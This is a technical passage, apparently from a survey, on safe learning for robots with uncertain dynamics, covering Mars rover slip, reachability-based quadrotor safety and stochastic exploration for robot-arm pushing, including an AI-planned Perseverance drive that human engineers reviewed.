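Suppose an action commands a distance d and the slip is s, which may be random. The rover moves (1 − s)·d. If the cost is the slip itself, then the mean cost in state x under action a is

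c̄(x,a) = 1 − (expected distance moved)/d

The right-hand side depends only on P and the known distance d, so a designer who knew the correct P would already know this cost. The same is true of a cost that is 1 when slip exceeds 60 per cent and 0 otherwise, because its mean is the probability that the rover moves less than 40 per cent of the commanded distance. C-UCRL assumes that the motion is known and the cost is unknown, and for these two costs both assumptions can't hold at once.

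An algorithm that ignores this connection can learn every cost correctly and still break its limit. In an invented example, a rover drives round a loop of 100 one-metre cells, commanding one metre at each step. Five cells are sandy, with 80 per cent slip, and the rest have none. Under the designers' P, the rover moves one cell per step everywhere. The rover learns that each step in sand costs 0.8, so it predicts an average cost of 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 per step, within the limit of 0.05. But at 80 per cent slip, each sandy cell takes five steps to cross. The rover therefore spends 25 of every 120 steps in sand, and its average cost is about 0.167 per step, more than three times the limit.

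Every slip measurement in this example also provided the missing information about how far the rover moved, since a slip of 0.8 meant that it moved 20 cm. C-UCRL would use the measurement to update its cost estimate but not its transition model P. A better algorithm would learn one model of slip and use it to compute both the costs and the transition probabilities.

Sand can also break these methods' shared assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A state that includes only position omits how deep the wheels are and whether they have already churned up the ground. Opportunity began its first and fiftieth metres of wheel spin in the dune from almost the same position, but by the fiftieth its wheels had dug in. Designers can restore the assumption by adding sinkage and soil condition to the state, but this creates many more states to learn about.

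Planning with known moves between cells may still work where slip is low, because the rover can keep driving until it arrives. At 30 per cent slip, one metre of progress takes about 1.4 metres of wheel travel. At 80 per cent it takes 5 metres, and at the rate of Opportunity's escape drives it takes 177. SafeMDP could therefore use a limit on slip as its safety test, but it would still need to predict slip before the rover enters a cell, even where slip changes abruptly. A Gaussian process that assumes smooth variation would have given little warning of the edge of Spirit's buried crater.

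Sand also makes it harder for a rover to find a way back. In field tests on a soil slope, Angelova and colleagues measured a small negative slip downhill and a much larger positive slip uphill. A rover can therefore enter a hollow easily and be unable to climb out by the same route. Hidden Valley had navigable exits only at its two ends, so a rover that lost traction in the middle could not have escaped over the side.

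### What operators treat as known

Rover operators work without a complete model of the soil. They treat some quantities as known, choose routes where the unknown ones should matter little, and have the rover stop if the unknowns turn out to matter.

Rover planners know the shape of the ground best. Orbital images and the rover's stereo cameras give heights, from which planners can calculate slopes and tilt. Bouton and colleagues cite an operational limit that keeps Curiosity on slopes below 15°. The SafeMDP simulation, which modelled the same rover, allowed planned climbs of up to 25°. But a tilt limit does not always keep a rover from getting stuck, because, as Stein and colleagues warn, local ripples can cause deep sinkage even where the rover hardly tilts.

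Slope–slip curves add some knowledge of the soil. Engineers measure them by driving a test rover on slopes of known angle and recording the slip on each. A planner can then read off the expected slip for the steepest section of a route. Each curve applies only to one vehicle on one kind of ground, though, and Angelova and colleagues note that even a small change to the pattern on the wheels can alter it. Extra weight matters too, because under the pressure equation above, with n = 1.3, a plate carrying 20 per cent more weight sinks about 15 per cent deeper.

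Simulation is mostly useful for explaining drives after they have happened. For sol 672, Stein and colleagues used ARTEMIS, which models the rover's mechanics, the soil and the terrain, along with single-wheel tests and drives of a full-scale test rover in the Mojave Desert. They attributed the slip to a combination of approach angle, ripple shape and soil. Arvidson and colleagues found that the Martian sand resisted shearing about as well as sand on Earth, so unusual soil is not needed to explain why the rover stopped in the valley. This gives some support to testing on Earth, but it also means that a test on the right kind of sand can mislead if the ripples are the wrong shape.

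The last safeguard, visual odometry, needs no soil model. The rover takes pictures as it drives, tracks ground features from one picture to the next and calculates how far it has actually moved. Comparing this with the commanded distance gives the slip. In a field test by Angelova and colleagues, the position error was 0.15 metres after a 7.5-metre drive, or 2 per cent, which is small enough to detect slips of 30 or 60 per cent over that distance.

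A check of this kind limits how far the wheels can spin before the rover stops. Opportunity's wheels turned for about 50 metres in the dune before the rover stopped. With a check after each 25 cm arc, they would have turned for only 25 cm. Operators can therefore drive safely with a poor model of P, as long as the rover can still get out after slipping for one arc.

The limit is hard to choose because a strict one stops the rover in places it could have crossed, while a loose one lets it dig in. Vasavada told Lakdawalla that there was no single threshold, and that the team set the safety parameters for each material and drive geometry. After Curiosity failed to advance 2 metres on sol 709, the team was considering switching off this progress check on later sandy drives, according to the mission log, to let the rover slip more before stopping. The check also comes late by design, and one wheel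 was already deep in the sand when Curiosity stopped on sol 672.

### Perseverance and the drives planned by an AI model

Perseverance, which landed in 2021, does more of its own steering. Human drivers on Earth normally set waypoints no more than 100 metres apart, and the rover's AutoNav software steers around obstacles between them. The software builds a height map from the rover's data and compares several paths across it. AutoNav works only with what is visible from the rover and cannot plan far ahead, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*.

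In December 2025, Anthropic's Claude AI models chose the waypoints for two drives by the Perseverance rover, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). The models used orbital images from the HiRISE camera and slope data from elevation maps to identify bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features, then generated a continuous path with waypoints. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

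Anthropic adds that the model built the path from ten-metre segments, then criticised and revised its own draft. JPL's engineers compared the plan with ground-level images, which the model had not received. These showed sand ripples more clearly on either side of a narrow corridor, so the engineers changed the route there. The change was small, but sand ripples had stopped both Opportunity and Curiosity.

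Before sending the commands, the engineers ran them through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and checked over 500,000 variables. JPL says this was to make sure the instructions were fully compatible with the flight software. Anthropic says the simulation also projected the rover's positions and predicted hazards along the route. Neither account mentions soil strength or predicted slip. A simulation can confirm that a command will execute as intended and that the planned path avoids mapped obstacles, but it can predict slip only if it includes a model of the soil.

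The demonstration is evidence from a real mission that an AI model can mark out a usable route, with human review. It provides little evidence about driving in sand, because the planners aimed to avoid it. In safe-learning terms, the AI model judged where the hazards were, while the onboard software handled the motion. That split is reasonable on firm ground, where a rover almost always reaches its waypoint.

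### Predicting slip before the wheels arrive

Visual odometry measures slip only under the rover, so Angelova and colleagues tried to predict it from a distance. Their robot used stereo cameras to map the height of the ground ahead in 20 cm cells, and stored the map. When it later drove over a spot, visual odometry or a surveying instrument measured the slip there. Each crossing produced a training example that paired the slopes seen from a distance with the measured slip, and a regression method learned to predict slip from the slopes.

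The proposed system has two parts, one for the type of terrain T and one for its slope:

expected slip = Σ_T P(T | appearance) × E[slip | T, slope]

The first factor is the probability of each terrain type, such as sand or soil, judged from colour and texture. The second is the slope–slip curve for that type, which the robot learns for itself. The experiments tested only the second factor, with the terrain type given.

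Most of the data came from a wheeled robot in a park. For each terrain, the method used the first 45 per cent of the images for training, the next 10 per cent for adjusting its settings and the rest for testing. The errors below are root-mean-square values as a percentage of the distance per step. The gravel figure uses slopes from the robot's tilt sensors because the visual estimates were unreliable there.

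| Terrain | Error in predicted slip |
|---|---|
| Asphalt | 3.8 per cent |
| Woodchip and leaves | 5.6 per cent |
| Soil | 12.5 per cent |
| Sand | 15.3 per cent |
| Gravel | 27.8 per cent |

The sand result is weaker than it looks because the robot slipped by a steady 80 per cent or so on flat sand, and the method learned a constant. The robot moved too poorly in deep sand for the researchers to collect data on sandy slopes. They did collect a small dataset of about 200 steps on slopes in the Mojave Desert with Rocky 8, a research rover closer in design to the ones on Mars.

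Errors of this size greatly restrict where a rover can drive under a strict slip limit. Suppose the limit is 60 per cent, the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15.3 points, and the operators accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of exceeding the limit at each step. The rover could then enter only ground with a predicted slip below about 13 per cent. With the gravel error, even ground with a predicted slip of zero would exceed the accepted risk. A predictor like this can help a rover avoid bad ground, but the rover still needs a check that stops it when it slips too much.

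The average in the formula can also hide the danger. If a patch ahead has a 70 per cent chance of being firm soil with 10 per cent slip and a 30 per cent chance of being sand with 80 per cent slip, the expected slip is 31 per cent, which matches neither terrain. A safety constraint needs the whole distribution of slip, because a planner that used only the average would miss the 30 per cent chance of dangerously high slip.

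A rover can narrow that distribution as it drives. If it measures 12 per cent slip on its first metre of the patch, with a standard error of 15 percentage points, that measurement is nearly 30,000 times less likely on sand than on firm soil. The rover could then treat the patch as firm if the rest of it resembles the first metre. That condition failed for Spirit, whose crust could give low slip measurements until it broke.

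### A controller trained in simulated soil

Another way to deal with slip is to change how the rover drives. Bouton and colleagues built ERNEST, a 75 kg rover with four wheels and two motorised joints between its front axle and its body. The joints can swing each front wheel forward or back and shift weight from one pair of wheels to another. A neural network controls the joints, updating its commands twice a second based on the height of the ground ahead, the rover's tilt and the forces on each wheel.

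Bouton and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning in a simulator with the Bekker–Wong soil model. They first trained separate networks on rock fields, steps, ripples and slopes, running 24 simulations at once for about a day, then used the recorded experience to train one network for all four. The reward increased with progress along the path and decreased with sideways deviation and with effort in one joint. Slip had no separate cost or limit. A slipping rover received less reward because it made less progress, so training treated slip as part of the motion.

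The simulated soil was a rough approximation. It did not deform, so each wheel met fresh ground even where another had just passed, and the rover could not dig itself into a rut. The soil constants were also uncertain. To match a pulling test on hard-packed sand, the researchers had to raise the soil model's exponent n from 1.1 to 1.9, possibly because the model assumes rigid wheels and ERNEST's are flexible. At a pressure of 10 kPa, with the other constants unchanged, this raises the predicted sinkage of a flat plate from about 3 mm to about 37 mm. For most of the training, they switched to published constants for the Martian simulant without tuning them.

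The controller nevertheless worked on the real rover without further training. The researchers compared it with the same rover using a passive suspension, on a 20° slope of sand on Earth:

| Sand | Travel lost to slip, passive | Travel lost to slip, learned | Energy, passive | Energy, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 81.9 per cent | 43.0 per cent | 21.3 | 13.4 |
| Wet | 100 per cent | 30.0 per cent | No progress | 12.8 |

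Energy is in milliwatt-hours per metre travelled and per kilogram of rover. On dry sand, the learned controller used 37 per cent less energy despite the extra motors. With this controller, the rover climbed by planting some wheels as anchors while it unloaded and advanced the others. The controller had not been trained on wet sand, but the sand's cohesion helped this gait, while the passive rover shook and became trapped. The learned controller also got the rover across ripples 28 cm high and 80 cm apart, a spacing close to its 86 cm wheelbase.

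Both dry-sand tests used the same slope and soil, but the share of travel lost fell by almost half when the controller changed. The probability in P that "climb to the next cell" succeeds therefore depends on the rover, the ground and the software that drives the wheels. If engineers update that software after measuring P, they have to measure P again.

ERNEST does not yet provide the kind of safety that constrained learning algorithms are designed to provide. Its 43 per cent slip on dry sand exceeds the 30 per cent limit that Opportunity's team set after that rover became embedded, and the published comparison gives one figure for each condition without reporting the spread between runs. An early version also fell into repetitive movements on soft soil until the researchers gave the network its own latest command as an input. Bouton and colleagues plan to look at simulators with deformable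 soil, and they suggest that force measurements taken over time, rather than at a single instant, could help the controller tell a soft slope from a rigid one.

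## A quadrotor with an approximate flight model and a learned error bound

Unlike a slipping rover, a quadrotor can't stop and wait for its operators, because it falls if its rotors stop. Its designers know a lot about how it flies, though, because its weight and rotor thrust are easy to measure. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, by Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, uses this partial knowledge by treating the dynamics as a nominal model plus an unknown, bounded disturbance.

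Their model of vertical flight has two state variables, altitude and vertical speed. The upward acceleration in m/s² is

k_T·u + k_0 − 9.8 + d(x)

where u is the thrust command, between 0 and 1. The researchers found the constants k_T and k_0 by running the rotors with the vehicle on a scale and recording how much lighter it became at each command. The disturbance d(x) covers everything the scale could not show, such as airflow near the floor and the effect of sideways corrections on lift. It can vary with the state x, but it always has the same value in the same state.

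The vehicle must stay above the floor and below a ceiling at 2.8 metres. These safety limits are known and only the motion has to be learned, which is the reverse of the problem that C-UCRL and SafeMDP address.

### States from which the vehicle can avoid a crash

A quadrotor that is 30 cm above the floor and falling at 3 m/s has not hit anything yet, but it may be too late to stop. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is a method for finding the states from which a controller can still avoid failure, whatever the disturbance does within its bound. It treats flight as a game between the controller, which tries to keep the vehicle away from the limits, and the disturbance, which tries to push it over them. If l(x) is the distance to the nearest limit, counted as negative beyond it, the value of the game is

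V(x) = min_d max_u [ lowest value of l along the flight from x ]

Here u stands for the controller's commands over the whole flight, and d for the disturbance, which may depend on each command. The safe set contains every state with V(x) ≥ 0. Real disturbances are not chosen to make the quadrotor crash, but a controller that can keep it safe under the worst disturbance within the bound can keep it safe under any other within the bound.

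The calculation also gives the best evasive action in each state. While V(x) is positive, the learning algorithm may send any command. When V(x) reaches zero, a safety controller takes over and applies the evasive action. The guarantee therefore depends on the error bound but not on the learning algorithm, which can be untrained or badly designed.

### How a larger bound lengthens the stopping distance

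Consider an invented quadrotor that slows its descent by 4 m/s² at full thrust when there is no disturbance. If the disturbance can push it down by up to D, it can count on only 4 − D. From a descent speed v, the distance it needs to stop is

v² / (2·(4 − D))

| Bound D (m/s²) | Distance to stop from 2 m/s | Fastest safe descent at a height of 10 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 m | 0.89 m/s |
| 1.5 | 0.80 m | 0.71 m/s |
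| 2 | 1.00 m | 0.63 m/s |
| 3 | 2.00 m | 0.45 m/s |
| Over 4 | Cannot be sure of stopping | None |

A larger bound makes the safe set smaller, and the set is empty when the bound exceeds 4 m/s². A cautious designer who picks a very large bound may therefore prevent the vehicle from flying at all.

A bound that is too small is more dangerous. Suppose the designers choose 1.5 m/s², but the true disturbance is a steady downward push of 2.5 m/s². At 2 m/s, the safety controller does not intervene until the vehicle is 0.80 m from the floor, but the vehicle needs 1.33 m to stop. It hits the floor at about 1.3 m/s with its rotors at full thrust. If the controller had detected the extra push at a height of 1.5 m, it could still have stopped the vehicle in time.

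### Learning the disturbance from flight data

The vehicle can measure the disturbance by subtracting the acceleration the nominal model predicts from the acceleration it observes. Fisac and colleagues fit a Gaussian process to these differences as a function of altitude and speed. The new bound in each state is the 95 per cent interval around the Gaussian process's prediction. A computer then solves the game again on a grid of states and stores the results in a table the vehicle can use in flight.

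More data usually narrows the interval and enlarges the safe set, but the set can shrink if the data shows a stronger disturbance than the previous model predicted.

The 95 per cent applies to each state separately. If the errors at 20 states were independent, the chance that all 20 intervals were right would be 36 per cent. Errors in neighbouring states are strongly related, so the actual chance is higher, but still below 95 per cent.

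For simplicity, the framework also assumes that the disturbance does not depend on the thrust command, although Fisac and colleagues say that the theory can be adapted if it does. If the quadrotor in the braking example carries a payload of 10 per cent of its own mass, the measured disturbance is a downward acceleration of 0.98 m/s² while hovering and 1.25 m/s² at full thrust. It grows with thrust because the model overestimates the effect of every unit of thrust. A bound learned from gentle hovering could therefore be too small in an emergency stop.

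### Checking the bound during flight

Solving the game again takes seconds or minutes, so the vehicle needs a faster way to react when the bound is wrong. Between updates, it adds each new measurement to the Gaussian process and recalculates the probability that the true disturbance at its current state lies within the bound. If this probability falls below a chosen threshold, the safety controller takes over, even if the vehicle is well inside the safe set.

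For example, suppose the model predicted a disturbance of zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², so the bound is ±0.98 m/s². If new measurements move the prediction to 0.7 m/s² and leave the standard deviation unchanged, the probability that the disturbance lies within the bound drops from 95 to 71 per cent. With a threshold of 80 per cent, the safety controller would take over before any measurement had fallen outside the bound.

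Retreating can work even if the bound is wrong in many places. The values of V form nested contours around the safest states, and the bound only has to hold everywhere on one contour between the vehicle and the edge of the safe set. The evasive action will then keep the vehicle from crossing that contour. Similarly, SafeMDP's transition function had to be right only for the moves the rover was allowed to make.

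Ideally, the vehicle would calculate the probability that such a contour exists. Available numerical methods could handle only about 25 sample points at a time, so the test flights used the simpler but weaker check at the current state. This check guarantees only that, with at least the calculated probability, the evasive action does not reduce V at that moment. It does not guarantee that the vehicle stays safe for the rest of the flight.

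### Test flights with an untrained controller, a poor model and a fan

The quadrotor flew indoors, tracked by a motion-capture system. An onboard controller kept it level, and a learning algorithm adjusted the settings of its altitude controller. In the first two flights, the quadrotor had to alternate between hovering at 1.5 metres and at 10 cm.

In the first flight, the bound was fixed at ±1.5 m/s² and the learned controller's settings all started at zero, so the quadrotor began to fall. When it reached the edge of the safe set, the safety controller applied full thrust and stopped it just above the floor. The two controllers then alternated for a while. The learned controller could climb after about 40 seconds and was roughly following the target by 60 seconds, and the quadrotor never crashed during the flight.

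The safety controller also slowed learning, because the algorithm got no information about its own commands while the controller was overriding them. Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues had tried to fix this in an earlier version of the framework, described in *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2014). In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, they added a penalty that grew near the edge of the safe set. The safety controller then intervened less often, and the cart learned the task sooner.

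Fisac and colleagues tested the updates in their second flight. The quadrotor started with the same ±1.5 m/s² bound, then took about 2 seconds to compute a new one from its first 10 seconds of data. This was too little data for a good model, and the new safe set was too large. Soon the measured disturbances came close to the edge of the bound, and the safety controller repeatedly kept the vehicle away from the floor. A third model, based on 20 seconds of data, gave a safe set between the first two in size. After that, low confidence caused no more interventions.

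The third flight used a lighter quadrotor and a bound of ±2 m/s², which was ample in still air. After about 45 seconds, the researchers switched on a floor fan that blew sideways and slightly upwards. The quadrotor had to use some of its thrust to hold its position against the wind, and this disturbed its altitude. It hit the ground repeatedly without the confidence check, but when the check was on, it detected the mismatch and stayed out of the affected region for the rest of the flight.

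Akametalu and colleagues ran a harsher test, in which the initial bound was a tenth of the one they had used before and was wrong everywhere. Without the check, the quadrotor hit the ground twice. With it, the quadrotor retreated to the safest known state and stayed there until it had computed a better model. No contour in this test satisfied the theorem's condition, so the theorem did not guarantee the safe outcome.

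These flights are good evidence that checking a model in flight can prevent crashes that a fixed bound would allow. However, there were only a few flights, and the fan's effect grew towards the floor, which made the task easier because the vehicle could detect the wind while it still had room to stop.

In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026) predict the disturbance over the next few time steps from recent disturbances, and set the bound at three standard deviations either side of the predicted mean. They tested this on a small drone in a narrowing artificial canyon, where air bounces back off the walls. They report that the drone could explore more freely than with a fixed worst-case bound, with no loss of safety. They note that the method does not cover a person abruptly pushing the drone, since recent disturbances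 give no warning of a sudden push.

A bound also has to cover the combined effect of all errors. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) plans the movements of a four-legged robot on the assumption that disturbances stay below 0.5 m/s. In tests before the hardware trials, the disturbances were 0.4 m/s, but the robot also did not follow the planner's commands exactly, and the two errors together could exceed the bound. The share of runs in which the robot reached its goal safely fell to 81 per cent.

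### Why the flight model has only two state variables

The model has only two state variables, although a quadrotor can also move sideways, tilt and spin. The researchers kept it small because the computation needed to solve the game on a grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 values for each variable, a two-variable grid has 10,000 points and a six-variable grid has a trillion. A small model makes the game solvable, but the disturbance must then account for more of the vehicle's behaviour, so it needs a larger bound.

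Hadjiloizou and colleagues describe the reachable states with zonotopes instead of a grid. Zonotopes are symmetric, flat-faced shapes that a computer can add and transform quickly. Using them requires a linear approximation of the dynamics, and the disturbance bound must also cover the error of that approximation.

Other researchers train a neural network to approximate V. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) does this for a six-variable quadrotor in wind of up to 3 m/s. A limit on wind speed is easier to justify than a limit on unexplained acceleration, because designers can look up how windy a site gets.

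A learned approximation of the safe set can be wrong even if the disturbance bound is right. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) tests a ten-variable quadrotor among spherical obstacles, a problem too large for an exact grid solution. When simulated flights started from states that an earlier method, DeepReach, had classified as safe, between 0.1 and 13.2 per cent ended in a collision, depending on the setting. With the paper's new method, the figure was 0.004 to 0.16 per cent. Among dense obstacles, however, it recognised only 79 per cent of the reference safe set.

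Verifying a learned safe set is also difficult. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) compares several methods on tasks that include flying a 13-variable quadrotor through a gate, and reports that only its own method produced any verified safe states.

### Tuning a controller without a flight model

Designers who only want to improve an existing controller may not need a flight model. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) treat each whole flight as a single measurement. They choose a set of controller parameters a, fly the quadrotor and record a performance score J(a). A Gaussian process then predicts the scores of parameters they have not tried.

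The algorithm, a modified version of SafeOpt, tries new parameters only if a pessimistic prediction of their score, two standard deviations below the mean, is above a minimum J_min. Among these, it considers the ones that might be the best and the ones whose results might show that others are safe. It then flies with those whose score is most uncertain. In the quadrotor experiments, it found the best parameters without a failure.

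This approach has three requirements in place of known dynamics, and the first is a controller that already works. The untrained controller in the first test flight above would have crashed on its first evaluation, before SafeOpt had learned anything.

The second is a small number of parameters, because the algorithm has to assess every combination of their values. With 20 values for each parameter, two parameters give 400 combinations and six give 64 million.

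The third is that dangerous flights must get low scores. Berkenkamp and colleagues argue that an unstable controller normally scores much worse over a long enough flight. But a flight that tracks its target well could get a high score even if it passes 1 cm above a table.

The dynamics still determine every controller's score. If the quadrotor gets a heavier battery, the old scores no longer apply, and parameters that were safe may not be. With a flight model, the designers could change the mass and recalculate the safe set, but SafeOpt would need new flights.

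### How accurate the model has to be

A quadrotor that only hovers in the middle of a room can tolerate a poor flight model, but it needs a more accurate one, at least near the floor, if it has to follow a path there. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for when to stop learning the model, based on how accurate it needs to be for the task.

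Their algorithm, SageDynX, narrows a model set as it collects data and uses the set to calculate two plans:

1. The optimistic plan earns the most reward under the most favourable model in the set.
2. The pessimistic plan meets the safety limits under every model in the set, and comes with a lower bound on its reward.

Learning stops when the pessimistic plan's guaranteed reward is within a chosen tolerance of the optimistic plan's reward, because better knowledge of the dynamics could not then improve performance by much. Otherwise the robot flies somewhere it can learn more about the dynamics, always keeping a safe way back to a known safe set. It may never learn the dynamics of regions that no good plan would use.

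Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with a probability the user chooses, the robot stays safe throughout and reaches near-optimal performance in finite time. Unlike the episodic algorithms for unknown P, SageDynX does not need anyone to return the robot to its starting point. The proof makes these assumptions:

- The reward and the safety limits are known, and the random noise in the motion has a known bound.
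- The dynamics are smooth enough for a Gaussian process to model, with a known limit on their complexity.
- Small changes in state or action cause only proportionately small changes in the outcome.
- The robot starts in a safe set where it can remain, and where it can steer between any two states in limited time, under every model still considered possible.
- Inside that set, the dynamics are already known to within a small tolerance.

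The last two assumptions require substantial prior knowledge. For a quadrotor, this could be a good model of flight near hover. SageDynX therefore starts with an accurate local model and extends it to faster or more difficult flight.

The accuracy needed at each step depends on whether errors grow or fade. Suppose each step multiplies an existing position error by at most L, and the model adds a new error of 1 mm per step. After 31 steps, the planning horizon in the drone simulation, the total error is at most 9.6 mm if L is 0.9, 31 mm if L is 1, and 182 mm if L is 1.1. A feedback controller that damps errors can therefore make the same model accurate enough for a much tighter space.

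Greater accuracy also takes much more data. For a system with six state variables and a standard smooth Gaussian process, halving the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.05 multiplies the upper bound on the number of samples by about 94, ignoring constants. The lower bound that Prajapat and colleagues prove for any algorithm rises by a factor of about 9. The guarantee also can't be tighter than a certain multiple of the noise bound.

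SageDynX was tested on a simulated drone that had to trace a heart shape while learning its own dynamics. Its total deviation from the path of a drone with perfect knowledge was about a tenth as large as with two alternatives, one that never learned and one that explored for 500 steps before starting the task. The drone did not violate the safety limits in this test. However, the program checked each plan against 15 sampled models instead of the whole set, and left out the extra safety margin that the theory requires for this shortcut. The simulated wind was also constant, so the drone never faced a change like the fan switching on.

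## A robot arm pushing objects of unknown weight and stability

A robot arm bolted to a table moves more predictably than a drone until it touches something. How a can responds to a push depends on its weight, balance and friction with the table, which the arm's maker doesn't know. In *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) propose an algorithm for such cases. It treats the result of each move as random with a known probability distribution, and safety and performance as unknown functions of the state.

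### Free motion and contact

The torques that an arm's motors must supply are

τ = M(θ)·θ̈ + C(θ,θ̇)·θ̇ + g(θ) + f(θ̇) + J(θ)ᵀ·F

Here θ stands for the joint angles, θ̇ for their speeds and θ̈ for their accelerations. The first four terms cover inertia, the forces that moving joints exert on each other, gravity and joint friction. They describe the arm itself, so its maker can measure them. In the last term, F is the force the hand exerts on an object, which depends on the object, and J(θ)ᵀ converts this force into joint torques.

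Even the model of the arm itself is not exact. *Reproducible Dynamic Parameter Identification for a Low-Cost Robot Arm* (2026) tests a fitted model on separate recordings. The model's torque errors averaged 7.8 per cent of each joint's range, and varied from 3.5 per cent at the first joint to 13.2 per cent at a light joint near the hand. *Dynamic Parameter Identification of a Curtain Wall Installation Robotic Arm* (2025) reports torque errors with a standard deviation below 0.4 newton-metres for a six-joint arm that installs building façades.

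These errors have little effect on where the arm goes, because joint sensors measure its position and a controller corrects it. In *More than a Million Ways to Be Pushed*, Yu, Bauza and colleagues (2016) used an industrial arm and knew the position of its pusher to within 0.1 mm. The friction under the steel blocks it pushed was much less certain. After 100 passes, the friction coefficient (the friction force divided by the block's weight) had fallen by 2 to 22 per cent, depending on the surface. On polyurethane, it was about 1.5 times as high in some directions as in others, and it rose from about 0.3 in slow pushes to 1.0 in fast ones.

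Identical commands can have different results. *A Probabilistic Data-Driven Model for Planar Pushing* (2017) reports an experiment in which the arm repeated each of more than 300 pushes 100 times. The variation was 10 to 40 per cent of the expected motion, and some pushes had several distinct outcomes. But Ma and Rodriguez (2018), in *Friction Variability in Planar Pushing Data*, found that much of this apparent randomness had a mechanical cause. Friction depended on direction, and the block's starting angle on the surface varied widely across the pushes. Given the starting angle, the result was almost deterministic. In a model that leaves out the angle, its effect appears as noise.

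For an upright object, friction also decides whether it slides or tips. Hyland, Xiao and Onal (2026), in *Before the Tipping Point*, compare the forces needed for each. If a slow, horizontal push lands at height h, and the centre of mass is a horizontal distance r from the edge the object would tip over, the object tips before it slides when

friction coefficient > r/h

For a cylinder with a radius of 5 cm, pushed 15 cm above the table, the critical value is 0.33. If the coefficient ranged from 0.23 to 0.35 depending on direction, roughly as it might on polyurethane, the cylinder would slide when pushed in some directions and tip when pushed in others. If a hidden weight moved the centre of mass 2 cm towards the far edge, the critical value would drop to 0.2 and the cylinder would tip at every coefficient in that range. *ArtReg* (2025) points out that an object with a weight hidden inside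 looks identical to one without, so a camera can't detect the difference.

### Three conditions for a safe move

Shinde and colleagues extend GoOSE, the goal-directed successor to SafeMDP, to random motion. A Gaussian process again predicts safety, but high values are now dangerous and a state is safe if its value is at or below a threshold. On a grid of states, a new state must meet three conditions:

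1. **Immediate safety.** Its safety value is within the threshold, even on a pessimistic estimate.
2. **Safe return.** The robot can get from it back to the known safe set through immediately safe states, whatever random results its moves have.
3. **Safe arrival.** If the robot heads for it and ends up somewhere else, that place is also immediately safe and has a safe way back.

To check whether the robot can return safely, the algorithm works backwards from the known safe set. It keeps a state if some action has a chance of bringing the robot closer to the safe set and no chance of taking it outside the immediately safe states. It then repeats the check, allowing moves only between the states it kept, until there are no more states to remove.

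The pass must be repeated because removing one cell can make another unsafe. For example, from cell A, the robot returns to the safe set with probability 0.7 and otherwise drifts into cell B. Both cells are immediately safe, but every move out of B might end in a ditch. The first pass removes only B. The second removes A, because a failed return from A could strand the robot in B.

A state that passes has a return path that succeeds with probability 1, but with no limit on how long the return takes. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.35 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was, about one return in 75 takes more than ten attempts.

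These conditions are stricter than a limit on the probability of getting stuck. They would rule out a cell on a crater's rim even if the rover slid over the edge only once in a million drives. In exchange, the risk does not build up with repeated visits.

The conditions depend only on whether a result is impossible, possible or certain, so the designers need a correct list of each action's possible results, but not the exact probabilities in a full transition kernel P. If the list omits a result that can happen, the guarantee fails. Including a result that cannot happen usually only makes the robot more cautious, but it can also make the model show a way back that does not exist.

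In the first simulation, a ground robot had to reach a goal without entering hazards such as craters and quicksand. Each move took it to the intended cell with probability 0.35, and otherwise to the cell immediately left or right of it. The baseline was GoOSE with an added safety check on the next intended cell. In 80 trials across eight maps, the baseline reached the goal in 35 per cent and broke the safety limit in the rest. The new algorithm reached the goal every time without a violation, though its true violation rate could still be as high as about 4 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The noise was heavy, but it never moved the robot more than one cell off target, and the algorithm was given that limit.

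### Which guarantees survive in continuous spaces

The arrival condition cannot hold exactly if the noise is Gaussian, because such noise could move the robot any distance. In continuous spaces, Shinde and colleagues therefore average the predicted safety value over everywhere the robot might arrive. They approximate the result as another Gaussian and require its mean plus β standard deviations to be within the threshold. They also lower the threshold slightly to cover positions between the start and end of a step.

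They drop the return condition because complicated sets of states are hard to track in a continuous space. An optional setting also reduces β by 1 per cent whenever the robot finds nothing useful to do, to a minimum of 1.45. At that value, a move that barely passes the safety test has about a 7 per cent chance of being unsafe, even if the Gaussian approximation is exact.

| Condition | Grid of states | Continuous space | Several moving objects |
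|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate safety | Holds with high probability | Approximate | Approximate, ignoring collisions between objects |
| Safe arrival | Covers every possible result | Limits the estimated risk | Limits the estimated risk for each object |
| Safe return | Holds if immediate safety does | Dropped | Dropped |

The high-probability guarantee on a grid also requires the right smoothness limit and the β given by the theory. The experiments use practical settings instead, as the SafeMDP experiments did.

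In the continuous version of the ground-robot task, each method made 425 runs:

| Method | Reached the goal | Broke the limit | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoOSE baseline | 42% | 50% | 8% |
| GoOSE baseline, falling β | 48% | 51% | Under 1% |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer, falling β | 88% | 10% | 2% |

Shinde and colleagues say the continuous version still keeps the robot "instantaneously safe", but 7 per cent of runs broke the limit even with β held fixed. They attribute the violations and failures mainly to poorly chosen settings for the Gaussian process. Reducing β got most of the unfinished runs to the goal but increased violations.

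The noise had a variance of 0.1, and the algorithm assumed 0.1025. In a further test, Shinde and colleagues raised the variance in stages to 0.3 and raised the algorithm's assumed variance with it. Violations grew more slowly than with the baseline, but because the assumed variance stayed close to the true one, the test does not show how the algorithm performs when its assumption is far off.

### Several unknown objects

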